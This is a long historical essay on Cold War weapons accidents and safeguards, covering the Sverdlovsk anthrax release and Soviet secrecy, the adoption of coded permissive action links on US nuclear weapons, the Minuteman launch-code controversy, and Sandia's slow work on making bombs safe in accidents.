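Meselson and colleagues could not say what the staff of Compound 19 were doing that day, what caused the release, or why none of the known victims was younger than 24. They did no interviews inside Compound 19, so their count of deaths is best read as a minimum. Other estimates run from 68 to several hundred, but the higher ones rest on much less evidence.

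### The missing filter

Most accounts of the accident now include a cause. In the best-known version, which Alibek gives in PBS's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, workers removed a filter from an exhaust system on a Friday night and didn't replace it. The next shift started the equipment, and anthrax blew out until somebody noticed. Alibek guesses that the release lasted no more than an hour and a half.

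Alibek's account may well be roughly right, but it has much weaker support than the map. He became deputy chief of Biopreparat nine years after the accident, and the army rather than Biopreparat ran Compound 19, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. His timing is also doubtful, because April 2 was a Monday and the reservists could not have breathed in anything released for an hour on the previous Friday night. In 1991 a retired general gave the Russian newspaper *Izvestiya* another version that would fit a Monday, in which someone came in early in the morning and started work without turning on the safety filters. Meselson says he doesn't know whether the filter story is true.

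Later writers have been less careful. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, present the missing filter as an established fact and report that workers had already complained about clogged filters, neglected maintenance and spores in the laboratory's air. If this is true, the accident resulted from a safety shortcut, because people inside knew about the protection and let it lapse. None of these accounts describes the staff as rushing to catch up with the Americans.

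### Kyshtym and the R-16

The Soviet Union had also hidden earlier accidents in military programs that were legal. On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym, also in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. Fallout spread over a long strip of countryside. Soviet authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people out, many of them months later, without telling them why. The CIA had reports of the accident within a few years but did not make them public. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA released some of its files in 1977 after a Freedom of Information Act request. Critics suspected that it had kept quiet to protect the American nuclear industry, which stored similar waste. That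 motive is unproven, but the CIA's silence left people living near American waste tanks without a relevant warning. The Soviet government confirmed the accident in 1989.

The R-16 explosion is a much clearer case of schedule pressure. The Soviet Union badly needed this new intercontinental missile because the few it had were slow and cumbersome to launch. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted a first flight before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution in early November 1960. On October 24, technicians were repairing a fully fueled missile on its launch pad, though they should have drained it first. Nedelin sat nearby to hurry them along. The second-stage engine ignited by mistake, and the fire killed Nedelin and somewhere between 70 and 130 others. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not describe the disaster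 until 1989. Inside the program, however, a commission investigated at once, engineers changed the missile's electrical system and launch procedures, and the R-16 flew the following February. The missile's builders were able to learn from the disaster despite the secrecy, because the army needed the missile to work and had lost one of its own commanders.

### What secrecy changed

Secrecy probably did the most harm to people who had breathed in anthrax but were not yet sick. Most of the victims whose dates are known fell ill more than a week after the release, so a warning on April 3 would have given doctors time to hand out antibiotics to people downwind. The laboratory did not confirm anthrax until April 11, after at least 14 people had died. When medical teams did give out preventive antibiotics, they gave them to patients' households, although many people at risk had breathed in the spores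 at work. Police and health workers also spent time confiscating meat at checkpoints.

Once doctors knew they were dealing with anthrax, they set up a special hospital and vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Fire brigades washed the trees and the outsides of buildings. This would do little to stop an outbreak caused by tainted meat, so someone in charge may have suspected an airborne release.

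The cover-up's share of the blame depends on how soon the staff of Compound 19 knew what they had done, which no outsider has been able to establish. Meselson believes that the staff started the lie themselves, because no general would want to tell Moscow that he had killed dozens of Soviet citizens. Dhawan and colleagues likewise write that senior officers heard about the accident but that city officials and the Defense Ministry did not. Ustinov's visit suggests that the ministry eventually found out. These events fit Sagan's account of organizations that hide their failures from superiors well, since the officers were hiding the accident from their own government before anyone needed to hide it from the Americans.

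If a weapons test caused the outbreak at Aralsk, a warning would have mattered even more there. Officers who knew that a ship had sailed too close to the test could have quarantined its small crew for two weeks. Instead, the first patient traveled across Kazakhstan, and the city needed a mass vaccination campaign. Burgasov says he also had to keep trains from stopping there.

Secrecy did less to prevent officials from fixing hazards. In 1937, a senior scientist at a military institute near Moscow unknowingly caught plague in a vaccine experiment. He traveled into the city and infected two other people, and all three died. Zilinskas writes that Kremlin officials decided the institute had endangered Moscow and moved it to an island. Alibek's memoir says the leadership responded similarly to Sverdlovsk, moving the anthrax work to a remote plant in Kazakhstan. In both cases officials protected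 a large city, as one would expect of a government that fears its own accidents, but only after people had died. Workers worried about filters in a plant that officially did not exist could not complain to an outside inspector or a newspaper.

The secrecy did more harm to other laboratories and hospitals. Doctors outside the Soviet Union continued to believe that inhaled anthrax developed within about a week, although Soviet physicians had seen people fall ill six weeks after the first cases. Doctors need to know the true delay to decide how long an exposed person should take antibiotics, and it reveals nothing about how to make a weapon. But Soviet officials could not publish it without abandoning their claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. NASA had warnings about oxygen fires even without news of Bondarenko's death, but doctors had no other outbreak of inhaled anthrax on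 this scale to learn from.

The problem recurred in the 1980s. Tucker and Zilinskas describe a Biopreparat scientist who died in 1988 after pricking himself with a needle contaminated with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. A colleague caught the same virus a few years later and survived. Russian doctors published a report on the second case in 1994, when they no longer had to hide the work's existence.

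It is harder to say whether openness would have let other countries restrain the program. Alibek believes that if the United States had pressed the Soviet Union as hard in 1979 as it did in 1990, the program would have ended by the mid-1980s. He knew the program from inside, but his estimate seems optimistic. By 1990 a senior scientist had defected and told British and American officials what to ask about, and Leitenberg records that their appeals to Gorbachev still failed. In 1979 they would have had much weaker evidence and a less receptive Soviet leader. The secrecy around the atmospheric ignition calculation at least left the final decision with people who knew about the danger. In the biological program, by Leitenberg's account, military officials misled even the Politburo, so foreign pressure could work only if Soviet leaders could find out what their own army was doing.

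On-site inspections might have done more, and Compound 19 would have been an obvious place to start. Russia agreed in September 1992 to allow visits to its military biological sites, but its negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

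## Permissive action links: why coded locks were built

The American military had less freedom to keep visitors out of its weapons sites than the Soviet military, which let no outsiders inspect Compound 19. In late 1960 members of Congress toured nuclear weapons sites in Europe, and what they found alarmed them. Their concern led to the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a weapon. The armed services resisted it because they feared that a locked weapon might be useless in a war.

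The underlying problem is known as the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) told the Senate in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that a country that relies on deterrence must be able to fire its weapons even after a devastating attack. If a rival thought it could disable them, it would be tempted to strike first. But the country must also ensure that no weapon ever explodes by accident or without authority, because a single explosion could start a war. Measures that help with one aim often hurt the other. If a president lets junior commanders fire on their own, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by destroying the capital, but a confused officer could start a war by mistake.

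American planners feared a surprise Soviet attack that would cripple the country's ability to respond. According to Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, this fear is one of the main arguments for letting the president decide alone and quickly whether to use nuclear weapons. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer, describes secret American studies that all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. After such an attack, a lock that needed a code from those leaders would have disarmed the United States.

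By 1960 the services had also removed two older barriers to misuse. Truman had kept control of the bombs by leaving them with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but a paper sent to the White House with *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy* in May 1961 showed that the commission now held less than 10 percent of the stockpile. Early bombs had also been harmless until the aircraft's crew inserted a capsule of nuclear material. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott 2005) explains that from 1957 the United States built its weapons complete and sealed. Both changes made the weapons quicker to use, but protection that had come from distance and missing parts now depended mostly on guards and rules. The coded lock was partly meant to restore the lost protection.

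### American bombs on allied aircraft

According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe because it feared a massive Soviet invasion and could not, for political reasons, station a large enough army there to stop one. Its NATO allies flew some of the aircraft and operated some of the missiles that would deliver the weapons, but American law required the United States to keep possession of the warheads until war came.

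Five members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, visited 15 installations in eight countries in November and December 1960 with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist. Agnew later recalled an airbase where German fighter-bombers stood loaded with American nuclear weapons, with German pilots in practical control of them. According to the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, he asked a young American sentry what he would do if the pilots started to take off without permission. The sentry wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. In another version, the sentry planned to shoot the pilot.

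The anecdote comes from memory, but the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, described the same problem less than two years after the trip. In a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he called the American role "token custody" and said that, for all practical purposes, the United States had turned the weapons over to friendly nations. He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments or strong communist parties, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized the weapons. He worried most about France, where gunmen had just put seven bullets through Charles de Gaulle's car, because he thought de Gaulle was almost holding the country together by himself.

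Communications were also poor. The committee found that the Americans at one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach their commander in Paris. An ally trying to misuse a weapon would have had to overcome only a few guards, and an American commander might not have been able to get through to the base to intervene.

American officers were a further concern, though not the committee's main one. Bellovin quotes a general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, and had worried that Power "was not stable" and could, under certain conditions, launch the bomber force himself. Iklé had proposed locks at RAND in 1958, two years before the congressional trip, to guard against American as well as foreign misuse. The committee later gave the idea political backing.

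### From a laboratory model to Kennedy's order

In 1960, the committee had asked Agnew and another weapons scientist, John Foster, to look into such locks. On the trip, Agnew suggested an electronic device with a master control that Americans would hold. An atomic energy commissioner was traveling with the group, and the weapons laboratories began work soon after it returned. Los Alamos developed the lock with Sandia, the laboratory that engineered the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

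Agnew brought an early model of the lock to a closed hearing in Washington. Two people, each knowing half of a four-digit code, would connect a portable decoder to the weapon and enter the code. Small gears inside the weapon would then turn for between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes before it unlocked. Having a weapon would no longer be enough to use it, so an allied squadron that overpowered the American sergeant guarding one would still need the code.

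President John F. Kennedy received the committee's report in February 1961 and stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. FAS's *NSAM List* includes his April directive on protecting the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use. During that year's Berlin crisis, a task force under General Earle Partridge found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate. It recommended new steps to prevent anyone from seizing the weapons assigned to allies, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

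In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memorandum that became part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of technical difficulty:

- stop a single deranged person
- satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or a battle
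- make weapons useless to a group or a foreign power that had captured them

He thought existing safeguards already achieved at least part of the first goal. No available lock could fully achieve the last goal, because a captor with enough time might bypass the lock. But he expected the locks to deter unauthorized use by troops who already held the weapons.

Wiesner offered Kennedy five programs of different sizes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft ready for immediate takeoff. The largest covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in the European area, including those on American aircraft carriers. The White House estimated that the smallest would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963, and that the largest would cost about $23.4 million and take until August 1964. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the largest in National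 Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160).

Wiesner called this a "crash program", and it was one in the usual sense. He recommended producing the existing lock at once, despite its shortcomings, while engineers developed a better one. Where it didn't fit, crews would use mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the locks the same priority as the first long-range missiles. A crash program can therefore speed up work on a safety device too, if someone with enough authority wants it.

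The name also changed. Bellovin gives the original as "Prohibited Action Link", while Holifield was still using "Prescribed Action Link" in August 1962. By one account, officials chose "permissive" because it sounded less restrictive to the military. That is plausible, but the names overlapped for a while, since Kennedy's order had already used "permissive links" in June 1962.

### From four digits to twelve

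Engineers sorted the later locks into categories. Category A was an electromechanical switch for missiles, much like Agnew's model. Category B did the same job for bombs with fewer wires, which let a pilot enter the code from the cockpit. Category C, which many histories leave out, had a six-digit code and shut the weapon down after too many wrong entries.

The limit on wrong entries matters more than the length of the code. A six-digit code has a million possible values. If a lock allowed five attempts, someone guessing at random would have a 1-in-200,000 chance of success. With unlimited attempts, a thief with enough time could find the code by trying every value.

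Category D accepts several different codes, so headquarters can unlock one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked, and crews can practice with a training code that doesn't arm anything. Category F works similarly but uses twelve digits. In about 2005, the strongest locks were still on the weapons most likely to be abroad. Elliott's list of the American stockpile at that time shows Category F on the B61 bombs for fighter aircraft, the type the United States keeps in Europe, and Category D on the versions for the long-range B-2 bomber.

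Designers also moved the lock deeper into the weapon. The first locks were attachments, and an expert with time and the right drawings might have defeated them. In 1961 scientists at Livermore decided to make the weapon ruin itself if anyone interfered, rather than pursue an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and the later categories use the idea. This approach came close to the last item on Wiesner's list, which had been out of reach in 1962.

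A PAL only controls who can arm a weapon. It does little to make a bomb in a burning aircraft safer, and crews on alert may already have unlocked their weapons before an accident. Environmental sensing devices guard against accidental arming by keeping a weapon unarmed until it experiences the motions of a real flight.

### The military's case against locks

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that "No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." They considered the weapons in Europe safe enough, given the services' operational needs. General Lyman Lemnitzer, their chairman, made the argument to Holifield's committee in September 1962, shortly before he left to command NATO's forces. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but feared that American troops could be "disarmed, in effect" if a nuclear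 explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, or if communications failed.

This was a serious objection. Suppose that in a war there is a 20 percent chance that headquarters will be destroyed before it can send the code. Even a perfectly reliable lock would then leave the troops unable to fire in one war out of five. But the lock would protect against unauthorized use every day, in peace as well as war. Whether it is worth having depends on how likely war is, and on how likely an ally is to try to get past a sentry and use a weapon without permission. The generals had spent their careers preparing for war, so they had reason to give it more weight.

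Wiesner answered that the president could choose where to keep the codes. An officer at any level could hold them, and in an emergency headquarters could release them to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would make the weapons as ready for use as they were in 1962. He also reported general agreement that the lock was too simple to make the weapons themselves less reliable. These points answered much of Lemnitzer's objection. But if headquarters released the codes early in a crisis, the locks would stop protecting the weapons when misuse was most likely.

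Some of the resistance had little to do with readiness. Bellovin writes that officers resented the suggestion that the country couldn't trust its own military. In his account, they accepted the locks when they saw that they could then move small nuclear weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. If so, the Joint Chiefs were wrong about their general rule, because the added safety of a locked weapon let commanders put it where it would be ready sooner.

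Holifield complained to Lemnitzer that the administration had gone further than his committee intended. The committee had wanted locks on weapons within reach of foreigners but saw no need for them on American ships, where they might cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed. Kennedy's order covered American as well as allied forces, so on this point the president was stricter than both the committee and the Joint Chiefs.

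Fitting the locks took much longer than planned. When the Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, the Jupiters in Turkey still had none. At Kennedy's insistence, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. In 1974, ten years after the planned completion date, Greece and Turkey came into conflict over Cyprus, and the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region still had no PALs. Finishing the job took about two more years. In 1981, according to Bellovin, half of the PALs were still mechanical combination locks, the type Wiesner had recommended as a stopgap.

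Submarines went without coded locks for even longer. A submarine is hard to reach by radio and carries no foreign troops, so the navy relied on procedures that required much of the crew to cooperate. Bellovin found that submarine missiles had a comparable control system only by 1997, after the Cold War had ended. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) reports that missile crews on land and at sea now need an unlock code that arrives with the president's order.

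Those codes have not removed the dilemma. Blair and colleagues point out that a president who expects to lose contact with the military has good reason to send a universal code that unlocks every missile. If the president then decides to stop after a limited strike, the crews still have the code. Changing it takes about a day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which may need weeks to return to port.

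### Eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns Minuteman, the missile that made up most of the American land-based force from the 1960s. Blair, who had been a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, reported in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes to 00000000 so that nothing would slow a launch. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, had considered the locks vital and, by Blair's account, was shocked to learn this four decades later.

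The Air Force denies that a code of eight zeros ever enabled a Minuteman missile. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military gave this answer when a congressional committee asked.

Blair replied in 2015 with the Air Force's own manuals. A picture from the 1973 technical manual shows a panel with eight small wheels, all at zero, and the manual instructs crews to leave them there under normal conditions. The launch checklist tells a crew member to turn a switch and has no step for entering a code. By March 1978, the checklist required crews to dial in a code before turning the switch. According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, the new panels needed a code that would arrive only with the launch order, and the change was meant to end the launch centers' "independent launch capability".

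This is strong evidence for the important part of Blair's claim, that before 1977 Minuteman crews could launch without being given a secret number from outside. The Air Force may be relying on a narrow meaning of "code", since eight zeros that everyone knows are arguably not a code. But that would make its denial misleading rather than correct.

It is less clear that the Air Force disobeyed Kennedy. Blair accused it of violating the spirit of the 1962 order, but that order applied to weapons assigned to NATO, and Minuteman missiles were in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on locks for them until a feasibility study was ready. Elliott adds that an eight-digit code doesn't match any usual PAL category, so the Minuteman device may have been a different kind of lock. McNamara clearly thought he had secured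 the missiles, but it is harder to say whether setting the code to eight zeros violated any order given to the Air Force.

The 1977 change came from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer launch crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other near nuclear weapons, and the command needed a technical replacement. Blair says that crews had already been napping against the rules for years.

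Feaver calls this kind of behavior the "paradox of control". The more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find ways around the restrictions, often without telling anyone. Even an excellent lock can therefore fail if its operators think it will stop them from doing their job. The officers in Montana who rigged their missiles for independent launch in 1962 had similarly worked around their restrictions.

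### Soviet custody

The Soviet Union at first relied on keeping warheads away from the forces that would use them. Special troops under the Defense Ministry held the warheads in separate depots and could release them only on orders from Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis, the warheads for the medium-range missiles in Cuba spent most of the time in storage, miles from the launchers. Bellovin describes a system in which the military, the KGB and a political officer shared control. When Americans offered them lock technology in 1971, the Soviets are said to have preferred "people watching people who watched still other people".

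Separate storage prevents unauthorized use very well, but it makes a fast response difficult, and an enemy can bomb the depots. The Soviet Union could accept the delay while its missiles took hours to prepare. Later it kept missiles on alert with their warheads attached, so it could no longer rely on separate storage and added electronic blocks that crews could lift only with codes from the General Staff. At sea, the Soviet Union had the same problem as the United States. Each of the four submarines it sent toward Cuba in October 1962 carried a nuclear torpedo that the crew could physically have fired without a code from Moscow.

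Much less evidence is public about the Soviet system than about the American one, so it would be risky to call either safer. But the Soviet example shows that a state can compete in the same arms race and keep strict control of its warheads without coded locks. Communist leaders had distrusted their own army long before the atomic bomb, and they had far less reason than American leaders to mount warheads on allied aircraft.

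### What the rivalry contributed

Rivalry with the Soviet Union created most of the danger that the first locks addressed. Without the fear of a Soviet invasion, American bombs would hardly have been on West German runways. The timing of Kennedy's order suggests that the locks helped keep the weapons there. According to the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), officials told the Joint Committee on May 1, 1962, that Kennedy had decided to resume sending weapons to allied forces. He ordered the locks five weeks later.

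A safety device that makes a dangerous practice acceptable may not reduce the total danger. If a lock cuts the chance of misuse per weapon by two-thirds, but the government then sends three times as many weapons abroad, the expected number of misuses stays the same. Nobody has shown that the locks led the United States to send more weapons to Europe. It might well have sent them anyway, in which case the locks clearly reduced the danger.

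A second motive was fear of accidental war. This also came from the rivalry, because an unauthorized explosion was far more dangerous when a Soviet arsenal was ready to retaliate. That supports Waltz's view that nuclear states have strong reasons to look after their weapons, though his view fits the president and his advisers better than the military services. The services, which would have to fight the Soviet Union, gave more weight to the risk that a weapon would fail, and Minuteman crews worked for 15 years without a real code.

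The delay is hard to blame on a close race. American officials had known since September 1961 that the missile gap was in their favor, and Minuteman grew to a force of 1,000 during McNamara's time in office. If a lead makes a country more careful, the 1960s were a good time to lock the missiles. The generals could answer that a lead in missiles didn't protect the headquarters that would send the codes, and Blair's account of the secret studies suggests they were right. Still, the command installed real codes in 1977, once the locks would save money, even though the Soviet arsenal was by then much larger and the threat to Washington was worse.

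Outside authority made the larger difference. Holifield's committee worked in complete secrecy, but its members had security clearances, scientific advisers and a say over the budget, and they visited the bases. The committee had the most influence over what its members had seen. They had visited European runways and asked for locks on the weapons there, and Kennedy's order covered those weapons. The missiles in American silos got locks only after the crews' sleeping schedule changed.

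## Protecting nuclear weapons against accidents, and how long it took

Coded locks did little to protect a nuclear weapon in a plane crash or a fire. Engineers at Sandia were warning about such accidents by 1959, and by 1972 they had designed good protection against them. In 1990, nearly half of the weapons in the American stockpile still didn't have it.

### Armed bombers in the air

The switch to sealed bombs in 1957 made accidents more dangerous, because a crash could now in principle cause a nuclear explosion even if the crew had done nothing to prepare the bomb. Strategic Air Command also began to keep some armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, and each extra flight and refueling was another chance for a crash. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), the purpose of the flights was to strengthen deterrence and counter a surprise Soviet attack, which could have destroyed bombers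 on the ground.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1958 that safety controls made an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor". Carl Carlson, a young physicist who apparently drafted Sandia's 1959 safety study, was less confident. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) quotes him calling safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". Carlson accepted that weapons ready for war could never be completely safe. The Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961) took the same view and aimed for "a satisfactory balance" between peacetime safety and military use.

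### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. As the first bomb fell away, cords attached to the aircraft pulled out its safety pins, as they would have in an attack. Its parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through most of the normal arming sequence before landing nearly intact. Its arming switch was still set to "safe", which kept it from exploding.

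The second bomb's parachute failed to open, so the bomb completed less of the arming sequence than the first. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's electrical contacts, which the bomb needed to detonate.

In 1969 Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident in a memo that became public in 2013. The Lincoln Daily News (2013) reported that, of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms, one did not work in the air and the breakup of the aircraft had defeated two others. The only working protection left was what Jones called "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". The switch worked as designed, so luck alone did not prevent an explosion. But Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that Jones knew aircraft had flown with such switches armed because of short circuits or human error.

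Five years later, in January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, a farming village in Spain. Seven of the eleven crew members died. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium. (The National Security Archive says three bombs, but Weaver and two other accounts say two.) Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and plants to the United States and searched the sea for 80 days to find the last bomb. Elliott puts the cost of the cleanup and later monitoring at $120 million.

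The third accident happened near Thule, where Strategic Air Command kept a bomber overhead to watch the radar station. On January 21, 1968, a B-52 on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway, killing one of the crew. The explosive in all four bombs went off. Crews removed about 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

The government ended the airborne alert flights after Thule. Stevens (2001) writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that Strategic Air Command had already cut them back after Palomares, supposedly because they were expensive and missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. If so, the military gave up the most dangerous practice partly because it needed the flights less. Ending them seems to have worked. A panel of physicists appointed by Congress found in 1990 that no accident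 since 1968 had scattered plutonium from an American weapon. Engineers changed few of the weapons in the 1970s, so keeping armed bombers on the ground probably accounts for most of that decade's safety record.

### How the protections work

An implosion bomb squeezes its plutonium core evenly from all sides, so the surrounding explosive must fire at many points at almost the same instant. A crash or a bullet is more likely to set off the explosive at one point. In a one-point-safe weapon, the lopsided squeeze that follows produces almost no nuclear energy, no more than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. This is the protection that mattered at Palomares and Thule, where the explosive in six bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion.

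One-point safety doesn't help if the weapon's own electrical system fires all the detonators correctly. Environmental sensing devices, which wait for the motions of a real flight, reduce that danger in missiles. They are less useful in bombs, because a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft moves much like one dropped on purpose. The Army objected to the devices in the late 1950s, arguing that an extra switch might fail in war. Sandia's managers offended the Air Force by calling them "goofproofers", and officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive.

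Early designers often assumed that a fire would make a weapon harmless by melting its soldered joints. Between 1969 and 1972, Sandia's engineers heated and burned circuit boards and found that charred plastic can conduct electricity. Wires that were supposed to stay separate could connect, and nobody could predict which ones. Many arming switches needed only a 28-volt signal, which a damaged aircraft might supply by accident.

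The engineers also tried to use a computer program to trace every way such a circuit could fail. They tested the program on the wiring of a hypothetical electric stove to avoid using secret drawings, but even the stove had too many possible failures to analyze. They concluded that they couldn't make a weapon safe by listing everything that might go wrong, so they looked for a design that would fail safely whatever happened.

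Their solution begins with a sealed barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. The arming signal can enter only through strong links, which are tough mechanical switches. One type lets the signal through only after it receives a particular pattern, typically of 24 steps, that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. If the pattern is wrong, the switch locks. A second strong link responds to the motion of the weapon's intended flight. Inside the barrier, the firing circuit depends on a weak link, such as a capacitor that fails at a fairly low temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the strong links or the barrier, leaving the weapon unable to fire.

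Sandia's tests supported a failure chance of less than 1 in 1,000 for each strong link, which implies a chance of less than 1 in 1,000,000 that both links fail if their failures are independent. The combined risk would be much higher if a blow or a fire could defeat both links in the same way, which is one reason to give them different mechanisms.

Two other protections keep plutonium from spreading. Insensitive high explosive is very hard to set off by accident. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), which contains the physicists' report, says that an impact at about 100 miles an hour can detonate conventional high explosive, while the insensitive type needs 1,200 to 1,300. A fire-resistant core has a shell that can hold molten plutonium for several hours in burning aircraft fuel. The shell would fail if the explosive around it detonated, so it is useful mainly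 in weapons that also have insensitive explosive. Such a detonation could contaminate about 100 square kilometers, compared with about one square kilometer for a fire.

### One in a billion and one in a million

Before 1968 the usual requirement was that the chance of a premature nuclear explosion from a component failure be no more than one in a million. Carl Walske, the Defense Department official who oversaw nuclear weapons matters, noticed that the rule was unclear about whether this limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. If it applied per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 weapons could have a 1-in-100 chance of an accidental explosion, which Walske thought politically unacceptable.

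On March 14, 1968, less than two months after Thule, he set separate limits for normal conditions and for accidents. In normal storage and handling, the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear explosion could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For each accident, the limit was one in a million. A letter that April also set a one-in-a-million limit for one-point safety, wherever in the explosive the detonation began.

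Suppose a country has 20,000 weapons that each serve for 20 years and only just meet Walske's limits. Suppose also that there are two serious accidents a year, each involving four weapons, the number aboard the bombers at Palomares and Thule. That makes 160 weapons in accidents over the 20 years. For risks this small, one can simply add the chances:

normal conditions: 20,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1 in 50,000

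accidents: 160 × 1/1,000,000 = about 1 in 6,000

The total chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in 20 years is about 1 in 5,600. Nearly all of that risk comes from accidents, although the assumed accident rate is deliberately pessimistic.

If half of the weapons in those accidents were older models with a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding each time, those 80 weapons alone would raise the total to about 8 percent. The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, but it shows why a slow refit matters, since a few thousand unsafe weapons can outweigh all the improvements to the rest. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts concluded that they couldn't calculate how unsafe the older weapons were.

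### From the standards to the stockpile

Walske's limits applied to new designs, and he expected them to add nothing to development time or cost. He was too optimistic, because engineers could not convincingly show that a weapon built to the designs of the time met the limits in a fire. Even after Sandia had a better design, the military was slow to adopt it.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1959 | Sandia's study warns about accidents with sealed weapons |
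| 1961 | Goldsboro accident |
| 1968 | Thule accident, end of airborne alert, new numerical standards |
| 1972 | Sandia develops the system of strong and weak links |
| 1974 | Sandia asks the government to refit or retire older weapons |
| 1977 | First weapon with the links, the B61-5 bomb, enters service |
| 1979 | First weapon with insensitive explosive enters service |
| 1984 | The government begins modifying older weapons |
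| 1990 | 52 percent of weapons have the links and 25 percent have insensitive explosive |

The first weapons with the new electrical protection therefore appeared in the late 1970s, but they lacked fire-resistant cores, which came later. By Elliott's count, only two types of American weapon had both insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant core in about 2005.

The United States could act quickly when it wanted to. While the circuit-board tests were under way, Sandia found a similar danger in the new warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the five or so already made, and engineers added fuses to the design.

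Safety improvements were harder to get for weapons already in service. In February 1974, engineers presented Sandia's senior managers with a proposal to refit the older bombs. Stevens, who had run the laboratory's nuclear safety department, writes that two vice presidents opposed it, arguing that it would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

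Glenn Fowler, another vice president, nevertheless wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that November, recommending that seven types of air-delivered weapon be refitted or retired and four others replaced. Until then, he wanted aircraft to stand alert with them only on missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Stevens says officials responded mostly by delaying, demanding detailed studies. Senior officials who came to see the burned circuit boards reacted angrily. The Defense Department accepted a later set of recommendations in principle in 1979, but weapon modifications did not begin until 1984.

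### Why the repairs took so long

Cost explains some of the delay. Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, the physicists on the congressional panel, described the strong and weak links as relatively simple and inexpensive, and saw no technical reason to wait. Weaver calls refitting the stockpile drastic and expensive. Both descriptions could be right, because adding the links to a new design is much easier than taking apart thousands of finished weapons. But the government had chosen to make refits compete with new weapons, which had priority in the budget for improving the stockpile.

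Waiting for replacements would have been reasonable if they had arrived promptly, but in early 1990 the successor to the SRAM-A, a short-range missile carried by bombers, was still in development. Bombers stood on alert with the SRAM-A even though experts had warned since 1974 that its warhead might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion if the aircraft caught fire. Senior officials had dodged questions about the missile for years. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney removed it from alert bombers in June 1990, after Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress, and The Washington Post published the story.

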